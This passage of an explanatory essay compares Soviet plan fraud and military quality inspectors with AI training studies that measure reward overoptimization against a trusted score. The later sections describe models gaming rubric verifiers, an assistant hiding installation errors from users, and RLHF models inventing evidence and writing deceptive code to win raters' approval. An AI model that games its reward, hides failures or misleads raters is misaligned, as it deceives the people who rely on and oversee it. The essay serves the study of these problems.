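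The courts punished conspiracy more heavily than fraud by one person. After allowing for the size of the fraud, Harrison found that each additional defendant added about five months to the average sentence. The heavier sentences may have discouraged people from joining a scheme, but they also gave those who had joined another reason to keep quiet.

Harsher punishment would not have made the Riazan pledge achievable. If Larionov had been too frightened to lie, he could have slaughtered even more cattle or refused to make the pledge, but refusing was also dangerous.

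Whistle-blowers exposed many frauds but seldom received protection from the authorities. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for a procurement office in Riazan, wrote to Khrushchev and the control commission to ask where all the meat was. The district party leader called a meeting where 13 speakers called Evtiukhin a drunkard and a degenerate. The leader also collected more than 60 signatures denying Evtiukhin's claims, and Evtiukhin backed down. When Moscow received a warning about another Riazan district, about 60 people there signed a letter calling it slander. They included the district's party secretaries and farm chairmen, who had the most to lose if the warning was true. A senior official later asked how he could have failed to believe so many comrades. In China, Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, in 1959 for criticizing the Great Leap and its false harvest reports,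 and other officials learned that such criticism was dangerous.

Pcheliakov constantly dismissed officials, which may have prevented serious fraud in Kirov but also made officials eager to report him. Moscow received 5,281 complaints from the region in 1960, many about his leadership. Moving officials often enough to break up networks that commit fraud also removes people who know the work. Pcheliakov's methods also did nothing to make his targets realistic.

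Mao finally looked for information outside the official hierarchy. After news of mass deaths in one Henan prefecture reached him in October 1960, he asked his security guards to visit their home villages and report back. Early the next year his deputy, Liu Shaoqi, spent two months in his home province of Hunan and learned how badly officials had inflated the harvest figures. The government then cut procurement and began to import grain.

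## Soviet military inspectors: what happened when quality was checked

The Soviet army kept its own inspectors in the factories that supplied it, so it didn't have to rely on the factories' reports. The inspectors could reject anything that failed their tests, while civilian buyers had no right to reject what they were sent. This difference allows a comparison within one economy, because planners drew up military and civilian plans in much the same way and factories in both sectors had output targets.

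### Why factories' own quality departments failed

Every Soviet factory, military or civilian, had a quality department that was supposed to approve goods before they left. *Quality, experience, and monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison, 2006) quotes from an October 1947 meeting at which the heads of these departments in armament factories explained why the checks didn't work. One said that the director ordered him not to scrap goods he had labelled substandard, and that senior managers settled 99 percent of disputes in favor of production. Another spoke of a colleague who had refused to approve defective goods without a written order. The director gave way but sacked him two months later.

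The people at the meeting wanted to be free of their directors, but reporting to the ministry instead would probably have changed little. Harrison and Simonov (2000), in *Voenpriemka*, describe an argument over this in 1938, when quality departments in the defence industry did report to the ministry. The minister proposed putting them under the directors, so that everyone would know whom to blame for defects. A senior army engineer objected that other factories already worked that way and their quality control was just as bad.

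The ministry had its own output plan, so it shared the directors' interest in quantity. When a factory called Red Etna missed its plan for 1940, a ministry official complained that the factory's quality department had started "rejecting everything just to be on the safe side". He went through the warehouse himself and labelled goods as serviceable, and the department's head lost his job.

### Inspectors who worked for the buyer

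In 1930 the army began stationing inspectors with its suppliers. One of its purchasing departments had 263 local agents at the start of that year. By 1940 the armed forces had 20,281 people doing this work, including hired civilians as well as serving officers. At 16 factories in Iaroslavl in 1943, 89 of the 144 people doing this work were hired staff.

Inspectors could enter any part of a factory, day or night, and read all its technical records. They tested the goods, rejected any that failed and could stop production. Managers had no right to interfere, but they could complain to higher authorities.

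The defence ministry needed several attempts to make the inspectors independent. In the early 1930s many factories set up bonus funds for them. According to a secret police report of 1933, the bonus normally depended on how much output the inspectors accepted, which gave them a quantity target of their own. A rule of 1934 banned these payments. Factories then offered inspectors flats, furniture and cars, or wrote to the ministry recommending them for a reward, and in 1938 the defence minister banned that too.

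The ministry also paid its inspectors well. At one factory in 1947 the officers earned up to 2,000 rubles a month, while staff in the factory's own quality department averaged 400. In the archives, Markevich and Harrison found only one specific case of attempted bribery, which the inspector himself reported, though they warn that some relevant files may still be secret.

### What the inspectors caught

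In the first nine months of 1940, a munitions factory made 6.6 million shell cases. Its quality department scrapped 2.7 percent of them, and the army's inspector then scrapped another 10.5 percent. At an aircraft factory, the inspector found up to 80 defects in aircraft that the quality department had passed. In early 1934, the Tula gun factory had to submit each of its 3,000 carbines for inspection almost eight times on average, and the inspectors accepted none of its 106 machine guns.

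These figures come from the inspectors' tests and from party and ministry investigations into why deliveries failed. They show what inspection could reveal, but not how good Soviet weapons were on average, because files on disputes contain the worst cases. Markevich and Harrison describe their evidence as qualitative.

Inspectors didn't refuse everything they knew to be faulty. One tank factory kept figures throughout the war:

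| | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted tanks with no recorded defects | 7% | 14% | 29.4% | 49% |
| Average defects per accepted tank | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Accepted tanks that had needed another test | 36% | 13.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

The factory had just been put together from plants evacuated from five cities, and Markevich and Harrison connect the improvement with its growing experience. In July 1943, inspectors across the tank industry eventually accepted 99 percent of the tanks they were offered. The army could see the defects, but quantity mattered more to it than quality.

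Even before the war, the army's supply officers were more willing to accept defective weapons than the troops who would use them, because the officers had purchasing plans to fulfil. In 1939 party investigators found that inspectors at one aircraft factory were accepting unfinished aircraft in return for a written guarantee. The head of air force purchasing had called the people who complained "cry-babies" and threatened to dismiss them.

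### Paying for the rejects

Stansfield Turner, a CIA director, called the Soviet method "brute force" because it combined high production with equally high rejection. In 1931 inspectors rejected more than half of all shells and rifle cartridges.

The army often paid for the rejects as well. Planners wanted to fix a weapon's price before production started, but factories were slow to report their costs, so the two sides agreed a provisional price and settled the final one later. The final price covered whatever the factory had spent, including on goods that failed inspection. In 1937 the finance minister pointed out that this gave factories no reason to reduce waste. Factories could also sell the rejects to other buyers, and goods were so scarce that a reject could fetch more than the official price of a sound item.

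Inspectors were also supposed to check costs, but they had far less success with costs than with quality. They could examine the shells a factory handed over, but factories withheld their accounts on grounds of secrecy. In 1935 the army was paying 123,900 rubles a tonne for a chemical that cost no more than 70,000 to make.

Markevich and Harrison use a small model to explain why factories didn't simply learn what would pass. Suppose the army expects each batch to be 10 points better than the last on some scale of quality, and rejects 2 percent of the goods for every point by which they fall short. Factories respond by raising quality 1 point above their own preferred level for every 5 percent rejected in the previous round. Quality eventually stops rising, so each batch falls 10 points short of what the army expects and the army rejects 20 percent. In this model, those continuing rejections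 keep quality 4 points above the factories' preferred level, and if the army stopped rejecting goods, quality would fall back.

### Why the army missed its plans

Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Defence Puzzles*, found that plans for buying weapons failed more often, and by wider margins, than civilian plans, even though defence had first claim on scarce materials. Harrison and Markevich argue that planning mistakes can't explain the difference, because military and civilian planning procedures were so similar. They also reject the explanation that arms makers lobbied for more orders than they could fill, as builders did with Soviet construction projects, because factories were often reluctant to take military orders at all.

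Some of the shortfall arose because the army couldn't find a factory willing to sign a contract, and much of the rest because inspectors rejected goods. A civilian factory could count poor goods towards its plan, but a defence factory could count only what the inspector accepted, at least if it reported honestly. So the worse record of the defence plans doesn't show that defence factories performed worse, since stricter counting could make their results look worse, as with the Chicago police records.

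### The supplier's hold over the buyer

Inspectors were strict about quality, but they often helped factories hide late deliveries. Harrison and Markevich's explanation starts with the army's dependence on its suppliers. Every year the army had to find factories to make new weapons, a search officials called the "contracts campaign", and a factory could refuse. In 1938 the only maker of a lubricating device for artillery turned down an order because its workshop was being rebuilt, and meanwhile began selling off the equipment needed to make the device.

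To replace a supplier, the army had to start its search again. Economists call it a *hold-up* when one side exploits how much the other would lose by leaving. In a market economy, the arms maker often has more to lose, because it has paid for machinery that is useful only for government orders. Soviet factories generally got their machinery free, so they had less to lose than the army did.

In *The Soviet Market for Weapons*, Harrison and Markevich give an example in which the army has 100,000 rubles to spend on guns. A good gun costs 1,000 rubles to make and is worth 1,000 to the army. A poor one looks the same and costs 500, but is worth only 250. The contract is for 100 good guns, and finding another supplier would cost the army 45,000 rubles.

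The factory can therefore cheat the army of up to 45,000 rubles before the army would do better to leave. Each poor gun that replaces a good one costs the army 750 rubles, so the factory delivers 60 poor guns and 40 good ones. Stalin can verify only that 100 guns were delivered, so he sees a fulfilled contract.

| | Good guns | Poor guns | Value to the army | Cost to the factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
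| Contract | 100 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Factory cheats | 40 | 60 | 55,000 | 70,000 |
| A secret bargain | 62 | 0 | 62,000 | 62,000 |

The factory has saved 30,000 rubles but the army has lost 45,000, because the poor guns cost more to make than they are worth. Both sides would be better off if the factory made fewer guns, all of them good. Any number between 55 and 70 would achieve this, and the table shows 62. But the delivery would then be 38 guns short, which Stalin can verify, so the factory will agree only if the army helps to hide the shortfall.

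Two ordinary remedies for a hold-up weren't available. The army couldn't take over its suppliers, since Stalin rejected proposals in 1927 to give it more control of the arms industry, probably because he preferred to keep soldiers and industrialists apart. The two sides also couldn't rely on long contracts, because the authorities rewrote every contract at least once a year and Stalin could break any of them.

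The model assumes that the army can never prove a defect, and in practice it seldom tried. Harrison and Markevich found only one case in which an inspector took managers to court for supplying substandard goods, and the court doubted the charges. But an inspector could reject a gun without proving the defect in court, and anyone could then verify that the factory was one gun short.

Factory managers could fight back by blaming the inspector. In April 1938, during Stalin's purges, a workshop chief at an aircraft factory wrote to the head of the secret police, accusing an inspector named Mikhailov of committing sabotage by scrapping good parts. The industry's ministry held an inquiry, upheld the charges and added that he had links to arrested "enemies of the people". The archives don't show what happened to him. Other inquiries backed the inspectors. In 1946 a director complained that inspectors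 were making him destroy good products, and a lengthy review concluded that the products were all substandard.

### Late deliveries reported as complete

In 1944 the inspector and the director of an armament factory signed a cable saying that the factory had fulfilled 101.5 percent of its April plan. Both knew that the total included goods from May. Senior army and industry officials had approved the false figure by 30 April, and the army official said he had done the same elsewhere, partly to provide for "the needs of the troops". Investigators found similar reports at tank and aircraft factories. One armament factory typically needed 5 to 20 days of the next month to finish a month's plan.

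Inspection had made it harder for factories to meet their plans with poor goods, so their difficulties more often led to late deliveries. Inspectors must have known about the delays, since they accepted the goods, but they had reported only two of the many cases that party investigators uncovered. They helped to hide the delays, much as civilian buyers did.

There is less evidence that inspectors actually kept silent in exchange for better quality. Harrison and Markevich infer this from the inspectors' strictness about quality and leniency about deadlines. But the false reports they describe come from the war and the years just after it, and during the war inspectors also accepted tanks with known defects. Urgency may explain much of the leniency. Markevich and Harrison mention that wartime officials in Britain, who had no dictator to deceive, counted unfinished aircraft, some without wings,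 as awaiting flight tests. The false reports also concealed delays, whereas the 38 missing guns in the example were a permanent shortage.

### How much of the difference was due to inspection

Soviet weapons were generally better made than Soviet civilian goods, partly because of inspection, but also because arms factories had first pick of workers and materials. The army was also a much more powerful customer than civilian buyers were. Frequently introducing new weapons worked against quality, because it made plans harder to meet and suppliers harder to replace.

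Comparisons within a single factory avoid most of these differences. The munitions factory's quality department and the army's inspector examined the same shell cases, made by the same workers from the same metal, and the inspector still found many more to scrap. Inspection kept those shell cases from reaching the troops. It is harder to tell whether it also led the factory to make better ones, because nobody measured what the factory would have produced without an inspector.

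The army also bought boots, but each boot inspector had to cover at least four to six factories and couldn't check any of them systematically. In 1937 party investigators found that at some factories up to half the footwear inspectors had accepted was substandard. Evidently a powerful buyer couldn't ensure quality without thorough inspection. But the boot factories also had poor leather, and the army's supply chiefs had knowingly lowered their requirements, so more inspectors might not have solved the problem.

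The army thought the inspectors were worth keeping. During the war it was desperately short of officers at the front, yet the defence ministry rejected three proposals to cut the number of inspectors by merging its purchasing departments, arguing that quality would suffer.

Civilian buyers often sent agents to live near their suppliers, but these agents couldn't reject anything and so had little bargaining power. In the 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev tried to extend the military system to civilian industry and put a former leader of the aircraft industry in charge. Harrison and Simonov judge the attempt ineffective. They think the military system had worked only because a limited number of factories got the best workers and materials, and the state couldn't give every factory priority.

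## AI training experiments in which the true score is known

The Soviet army had its own inspectors test the same shell cases as a factory's quality department, and so found what the department had missed. AI researchers can do something similar with a model in training. They choose a check they trust, such as a large reward model, a panel of strong models or a list of correct answers, and treat its score as the true output. Then they train the model on a proxy that is easier to obtain, and score its answers with both throughout training. The model never receives the trusted score, so training doesn't directly push that score up. If the proxy score keeps rising while the trusted score falls, the researchers can see when the proxy stopped being useful.

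### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this design to measure how a true score changes as optimization pressure increases. Fitting a curve takes many measurements, and human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one the gold model scored higher as the better answer. They trained the proxies, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.

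They then optimized language models against the proxies by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n sampling*, which keeps the one of *n* answers that the proxy scores highest. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To describe this, Gao and colleagues measured how far each optimized model had moved from the starting model. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as they differ. For best-of-n sampling it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

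best of n: gold score = d(A − Bd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(A − B log d)

A score of zero is the starting model's average. *A* reflects how much the optimization helps, and *B* reflects how strongly the proxy's faults lower the score. If *A* is 1 and *B* is 0.1, the best-of-n score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and returns to zero when *d* is 10. Nobody would get that far in practice, because even a *d* of 5 means choosing from about 200 billion answers. With a worse proxy that raises *B* to 0.25, the score peaks at only 1, when *d* is 2, which takes about 150 answers.

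Gao and colleagues fitted *A* and *B* separately for reinforcement learning. If *A* were 1 and *B* were 0.5, the gold score would peak at a *d* of about 2.7 and return to zero at about 7.4. Reinforcement learning moved a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so *d* is a poor measure for comparing optimization pressure between the two methods.

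The researchers found the formulas by trying different shapes on the data, not by deriving them from a theory. But the best-of-n formula, chosen using results for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting model, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

Larger proxies had a smaller *B*, so the gold score held up better. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 it was hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same *d*, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so at these sizes a more capable producer did not make the proxy less reliable. Gao and colleagues warn that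 their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

The fall in the gold score also rules out the harmless case from the statistical theory, in which errors are normal and independent of quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers are better in all the comparisons, a proxy trained on them may score longer answers higher at any length, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the comparisons.

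### Later tests of the curves

Some newer training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from people's choices between answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods on models that summarize Reddit posts, using GPT-4's preferences as the trusted score. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. When the researchers let the models move far, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

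Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too, although a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about as well. Unlike in Gao's experiments, the size of the language model mattered. Models with 1 billion parameters deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, deteriorated less and showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. This is less surprising given that the language model also does the reward model's job in these methods, and Gao had found that larger reward models were safer.

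Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of more comparisons, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the two were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise that score by only about 40 percent.

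They derived this limit from a simple model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. Comparisons can identify a good answer only among the answers compared, and the best of a larger set is only slightly better (see the earlier table of the best of 10 to 1,000,000 answers). The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the comparisons. For the smallest proxy, though, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root. They tested only best-of-n sampling and a similar method that reweights a fixed set of answers, so their results don't show that the limit has the same form when training changes the model.

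### Training on rubrics

Laboratories increasingly use rubrics to score answers to open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice. A rubric lists criteria for a particular question, such as "Lists at least three symptoms", and another model, the verifier, checks which criteria the answer meets. The reward is the share of criteria met, weighted by importance.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one in each subject. A panel of three leading models from different companies served as the trusted check, applying the same rubrics to the same answers. Before training, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong one,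 GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent in both subjects but costs much more to run.

With the weak verifier, the reward rose sharply and kept rising almost to the end. The panel's medical score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about halfway through training, then slipped to 0.36. Its science score rose only from 0.30 to 0.36 before slipping slightly. Training therefore improved the answers by the panel's standard, but its later stages raised only the weak verifier's score.

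Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the verifier's newly credited criteria all three panel members rejected, to see what the model was learning. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. These are shares of the new credits at each check, not of the total gain over training. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend, and the verifier's score closely tracked the panel's.

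The weak verifier's mistakes were mostly giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or merely covered the right topic. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. Training models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the weak medical verifier produced a similar rise in false credits, so the problem wasn't confined to a small model.

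The medical models also took HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians and a different model as grader:

| Verifier used in training | Start | Step 200 | Step 350 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.214 | 0.293 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
| Strong | 0.214 | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.316 |

With the weak verifier, the model lost about a fifth of its improvement after step 200. (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25 percent, but their published scores give 19.)

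Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a larger fall in the trusted score. They trained a newer model with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and tested it on different sets of questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the trusted judge. The judge cost more than 20 times as much per word as the verifier, so they used it only for occasional checks. On medical questions, the trusted score peaked at 31 percent around step 240, then fell to about 28 percent, while the weak verifier's score rose to 72 percent. On science questions, the trusted score fell from 67.5 percent to about 46. The two papers share a co-author, a source of rubrics and a weak verifier, so they are not fully independent evidence.

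### Why a strong verifier was not enough

When the strong verifier's score tracked the panel's, it looked as though training had simply made the answers better. But the verifier and the panel were applying the same rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore showed the three panel models pairs of medical answers without a rubric, one from the original model and one from the model trained with the strong verifier. With the rubric, the panel had preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

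| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90 percent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting, and less than 9 percent was for avoiding errors or other faults. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention, but impossible to list every way it might be wrong or misleading. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, met more of the criteria for including things, and contained more false claims.

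This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody trained the same model on a rubric with a different balance. The rubric-free judges were also instructed to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which could have influenced the result. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that the training had produced. Someone who wanted a thorough answer might prefer the original model less often.

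Better verification still helped. In both subjects, the overall rating fell less than half as much with the strong verifier as with the weak one. In science, the model trained with the strong verifier came closest to matching the original, but it won only 37.6 percent of the comparisons.

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers when given the rubric, then calculated how much less probable those answers were when the model was given only the question. This difference shrinks as the model learns to satisfy rubrics without being given them. With the weak verifier, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a laboratory could have used it to decide when to stop training. With the strong verifier, it kept shrinking to the end, even though the rubric-free judges preferred the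 original model. The measure can therefore be used to detect that a model has stopped getting better at the rubric, but not that the rubric is incomplete.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (*Better Call Reward*, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words. They tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions and told it to end each response with its answer. The trusted score was based on a list of correct answers rather than another model's opinion.

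| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with an answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The fall in accuracy came entirely from missing answers. Accuracy among the answers the model did give rose slightly, but that figure rests on only about 35 responses, and it fell in a smaller test. Unlike in Gao's experiments, overall accuracy did not rise early in training. In the smaller test it dropped from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45 of 476, presumably because the reward had nothing to do with correctness.

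Sahoo and Shenk call the result strategic abstention, and offer a proof that never answering is the best policy under such a reward. But under their assumptions, adding "yes" or "no" to a long essay doesn't lower the reward, so a model that answers can score just as well. A limit on length changes this. The software cut off each response at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the reward kept increasing up to about 308 words, which is more than would fit. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens. The model may have learned not to commit itself, or it may have been cut off before reaching the answer. Sahoo and Shenk say that they can't tell which, and that repeating the test with a higher limit would settle it.

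Even with an answer key, the researchers had to decide how to score a missing answer. During training they also tracked a score that gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 test questions, that score would fall only from 0.10 to about 0.04, because the original model was wrong nearly as often as it was right. A lawyer who fears wrong advice might accept this score, but one who needs an answer would care more that the share of correct answers fell from 50 to 7 percent.

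### When the trusted score is wrong too

Except where there is an answer key, the trusted score in these experiments is another proxy. Gao and colleagues regard this as the main limitation of their work. Their proxies were trained to imitate the gold model, so if the gold model overrated long answers, extra length would count as quality in the experiment. Their curves show the gap between the proxies and the gold model, but not how well the gold model reflects what people want.

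Yang and colleagues argue that a falling trusted score is still good evidence. A trusted judge that always scored 10 points too low would lower the whole curve by 10 points, but it wouldn't make the curve rise and then fall while the other judge's score kept climbing. They acknowledge that this argument fails if the judge's errors change as the answers change. If the judge unfairly marked down bullet points, for example, its scores could fall as the model used more of them, even if the answers got no worse. They therefore also examined the answers and found that the model had increasingly relied on formulaic responses.

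Mahmoud and colleagues also compared their judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using a scale on which 100 is perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, which is about as closely as human experts agree with one another on similar tasks. But the strong verifier also scored 80, so when the panel rejected a criterion that the strong verifier had credited, the panel may sometimes have been wrong. The weak verifier scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

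Two scores that rise together are harder to interpret, because the judges may share a weakness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, describes an experiment in which the training judges reasoned before giving a score. The trained models' answers also fooled the separate gold judge, and won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

Researchers can avoid relying on a trusted judge by planting a fault in the training judge. Because they know what the fault is, they can look for it directly in the answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test system of this kind. Planted faults may be simpler than those in real judges, but they show that training exploits some weaknesses faster than others. *Checking the Checkers* summarizes an experiment with eight planted biases.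 Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, taking longer when the bias had less to do with the task, and never exploited the other two.

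## Experiments in which human judges cannot check the answer

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from the choices of real people. If those people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, the training rewards whatever looks right to them.

### Raters who see only part of the work

An assistant that works on someone's computer may run hundreds of commands while the user sees only a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what a model learns from RLHF in this situation. The user infers what happened from the log and tends to prefer the log that suggests the better result. The training algorithm treats these preferences as if the user had seen everything. It therefore uses apparent value in place of true value, and with enough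 comparisons it favors the policy that looks best.

Lang and colleagues compare that policy with the one that is really best. A rater's *overestimation* of a policy is the average amount by which its results look better than they are, and *underestimation* is the average amount by which they look worse. In *deceptive inflation*, a policy looks better than the best policy and raters overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, a policy is really worse than the best one but raters underestimate it less, typically because it puts effort into impressing them. They give the example of a doctoral student who uses all of a weekly one-hour meeting with a supervisor to describe last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

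If the policy that looks best is not really the best, and the best one doesn't look best, then at least one of two failures must occur: raters overestimate the best-looking policy more than the best one, or they underestimate it less. This follows because apparent value equals true value plus overestimation minus underestimation. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

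### The hidden error message

In their main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The driver is worth 1 point to the user and a working copy of CUDA is worth 10, while a failed installation subtracts 5. The assistant can also hide a failure by suppressing the error messages. This subtracts a further *r* points, and the log then looks just as it would if the assistant had installed the driver and stopped.

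Suppose *r* is 5 and CUDA installs successfully six times in ten. A trusting user who sees only the driver in the log thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden failure. A hidden failure is worth −9 in total and stopping after the driver is worth 1, so this user values the log at −1 on average. If the log shows an error, the user values it at −4. Hiding the failure therefore looks 3 points better, although it is really 5 points worse. A suspicious user who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 80 percent values the same log at −7. These are the averages for each policy:

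| What the assistant does | True value | Value to a trusting user | Value to a suspicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

Training on a trusting user's choices produces an assistant that hides errors. The assistant shows errors if the user's suspicion is above 5/(5 + *r*), which is one half here. In simulations with artificial raters, the assistant switched between hiding and showing errors at exactly the predicted threshold.

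Suspicion can also make the assistant behave worse. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in five, trying to install it is worth −1 on average, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver. But the suspicious user values a short log at −7, taking it as a sign of a hidden failure, so training favors the attempt. This is overjustification, since the assistant takes a bad risk to avoid looking dishonest.

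Raters who knew exactly how the assistant behaved could correct for what they didn't see. Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training algorithm an accurate description of the rater's beliefs. This produced the best policy in three of four small tests where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The method can't always work, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so nobody can tell from the rater's choices whether they value the two cases equally. The theory also assumes that raters weigh probabilities in a way that real people don't.

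### Convincing people of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), human judges assessed answers a language model wrote before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct decisions. The researchers could check those decisions because several people without a time limit had established the right answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

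The reading model was trained separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because judges in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
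|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the specific reward, the reading judges ended up wrong more than half the time. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so differences in their accuracy don't affect it.

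The model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some arguments began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and one judge accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the judge wrote. One of them passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's own tests.

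Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly recognized faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance in this experiment. They warn that developers who look through a few answers may be fooled in the same way as the judges.

### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the argument without the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The language model received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage during training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o assess these shortened passages,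 and it judged that 86 to 88 percent lacked enough information to answer the questions.

They then repeated the training with the general reward. With roughly the original settings, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. The model had learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. They next switched to a newer model that could read the whole passage, asked it to reason before answering, and also gave the reward model the passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent.

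With the newer model and the passages withheld again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the large gain came from supplying the full passage. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the older model or how it was prompted.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that the restrictions were deliberate, since real raters also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions the restrictions. An appendix table does omit the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the language model's inputs, so readers could easily take the omission for shorthand.

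The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But the judges still accepted many more wrong answers after the model's training, even though they had the whole passage. A reward model without the passage is in much the same position as the user with the incomplete log, so the experiment is better evidence about training with a judge who can't check the answer than about training in a well-run laboratory.

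Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments, and without human judges. In the programming task, they found that about 30 percent of the problem descriptions had been cut off because they were too long, a less serious fault. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

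### Ratings given before the result

A rater may also be unable to check advice because its consequences come later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. Another language model played the customer, chose a product and rated the assistant.

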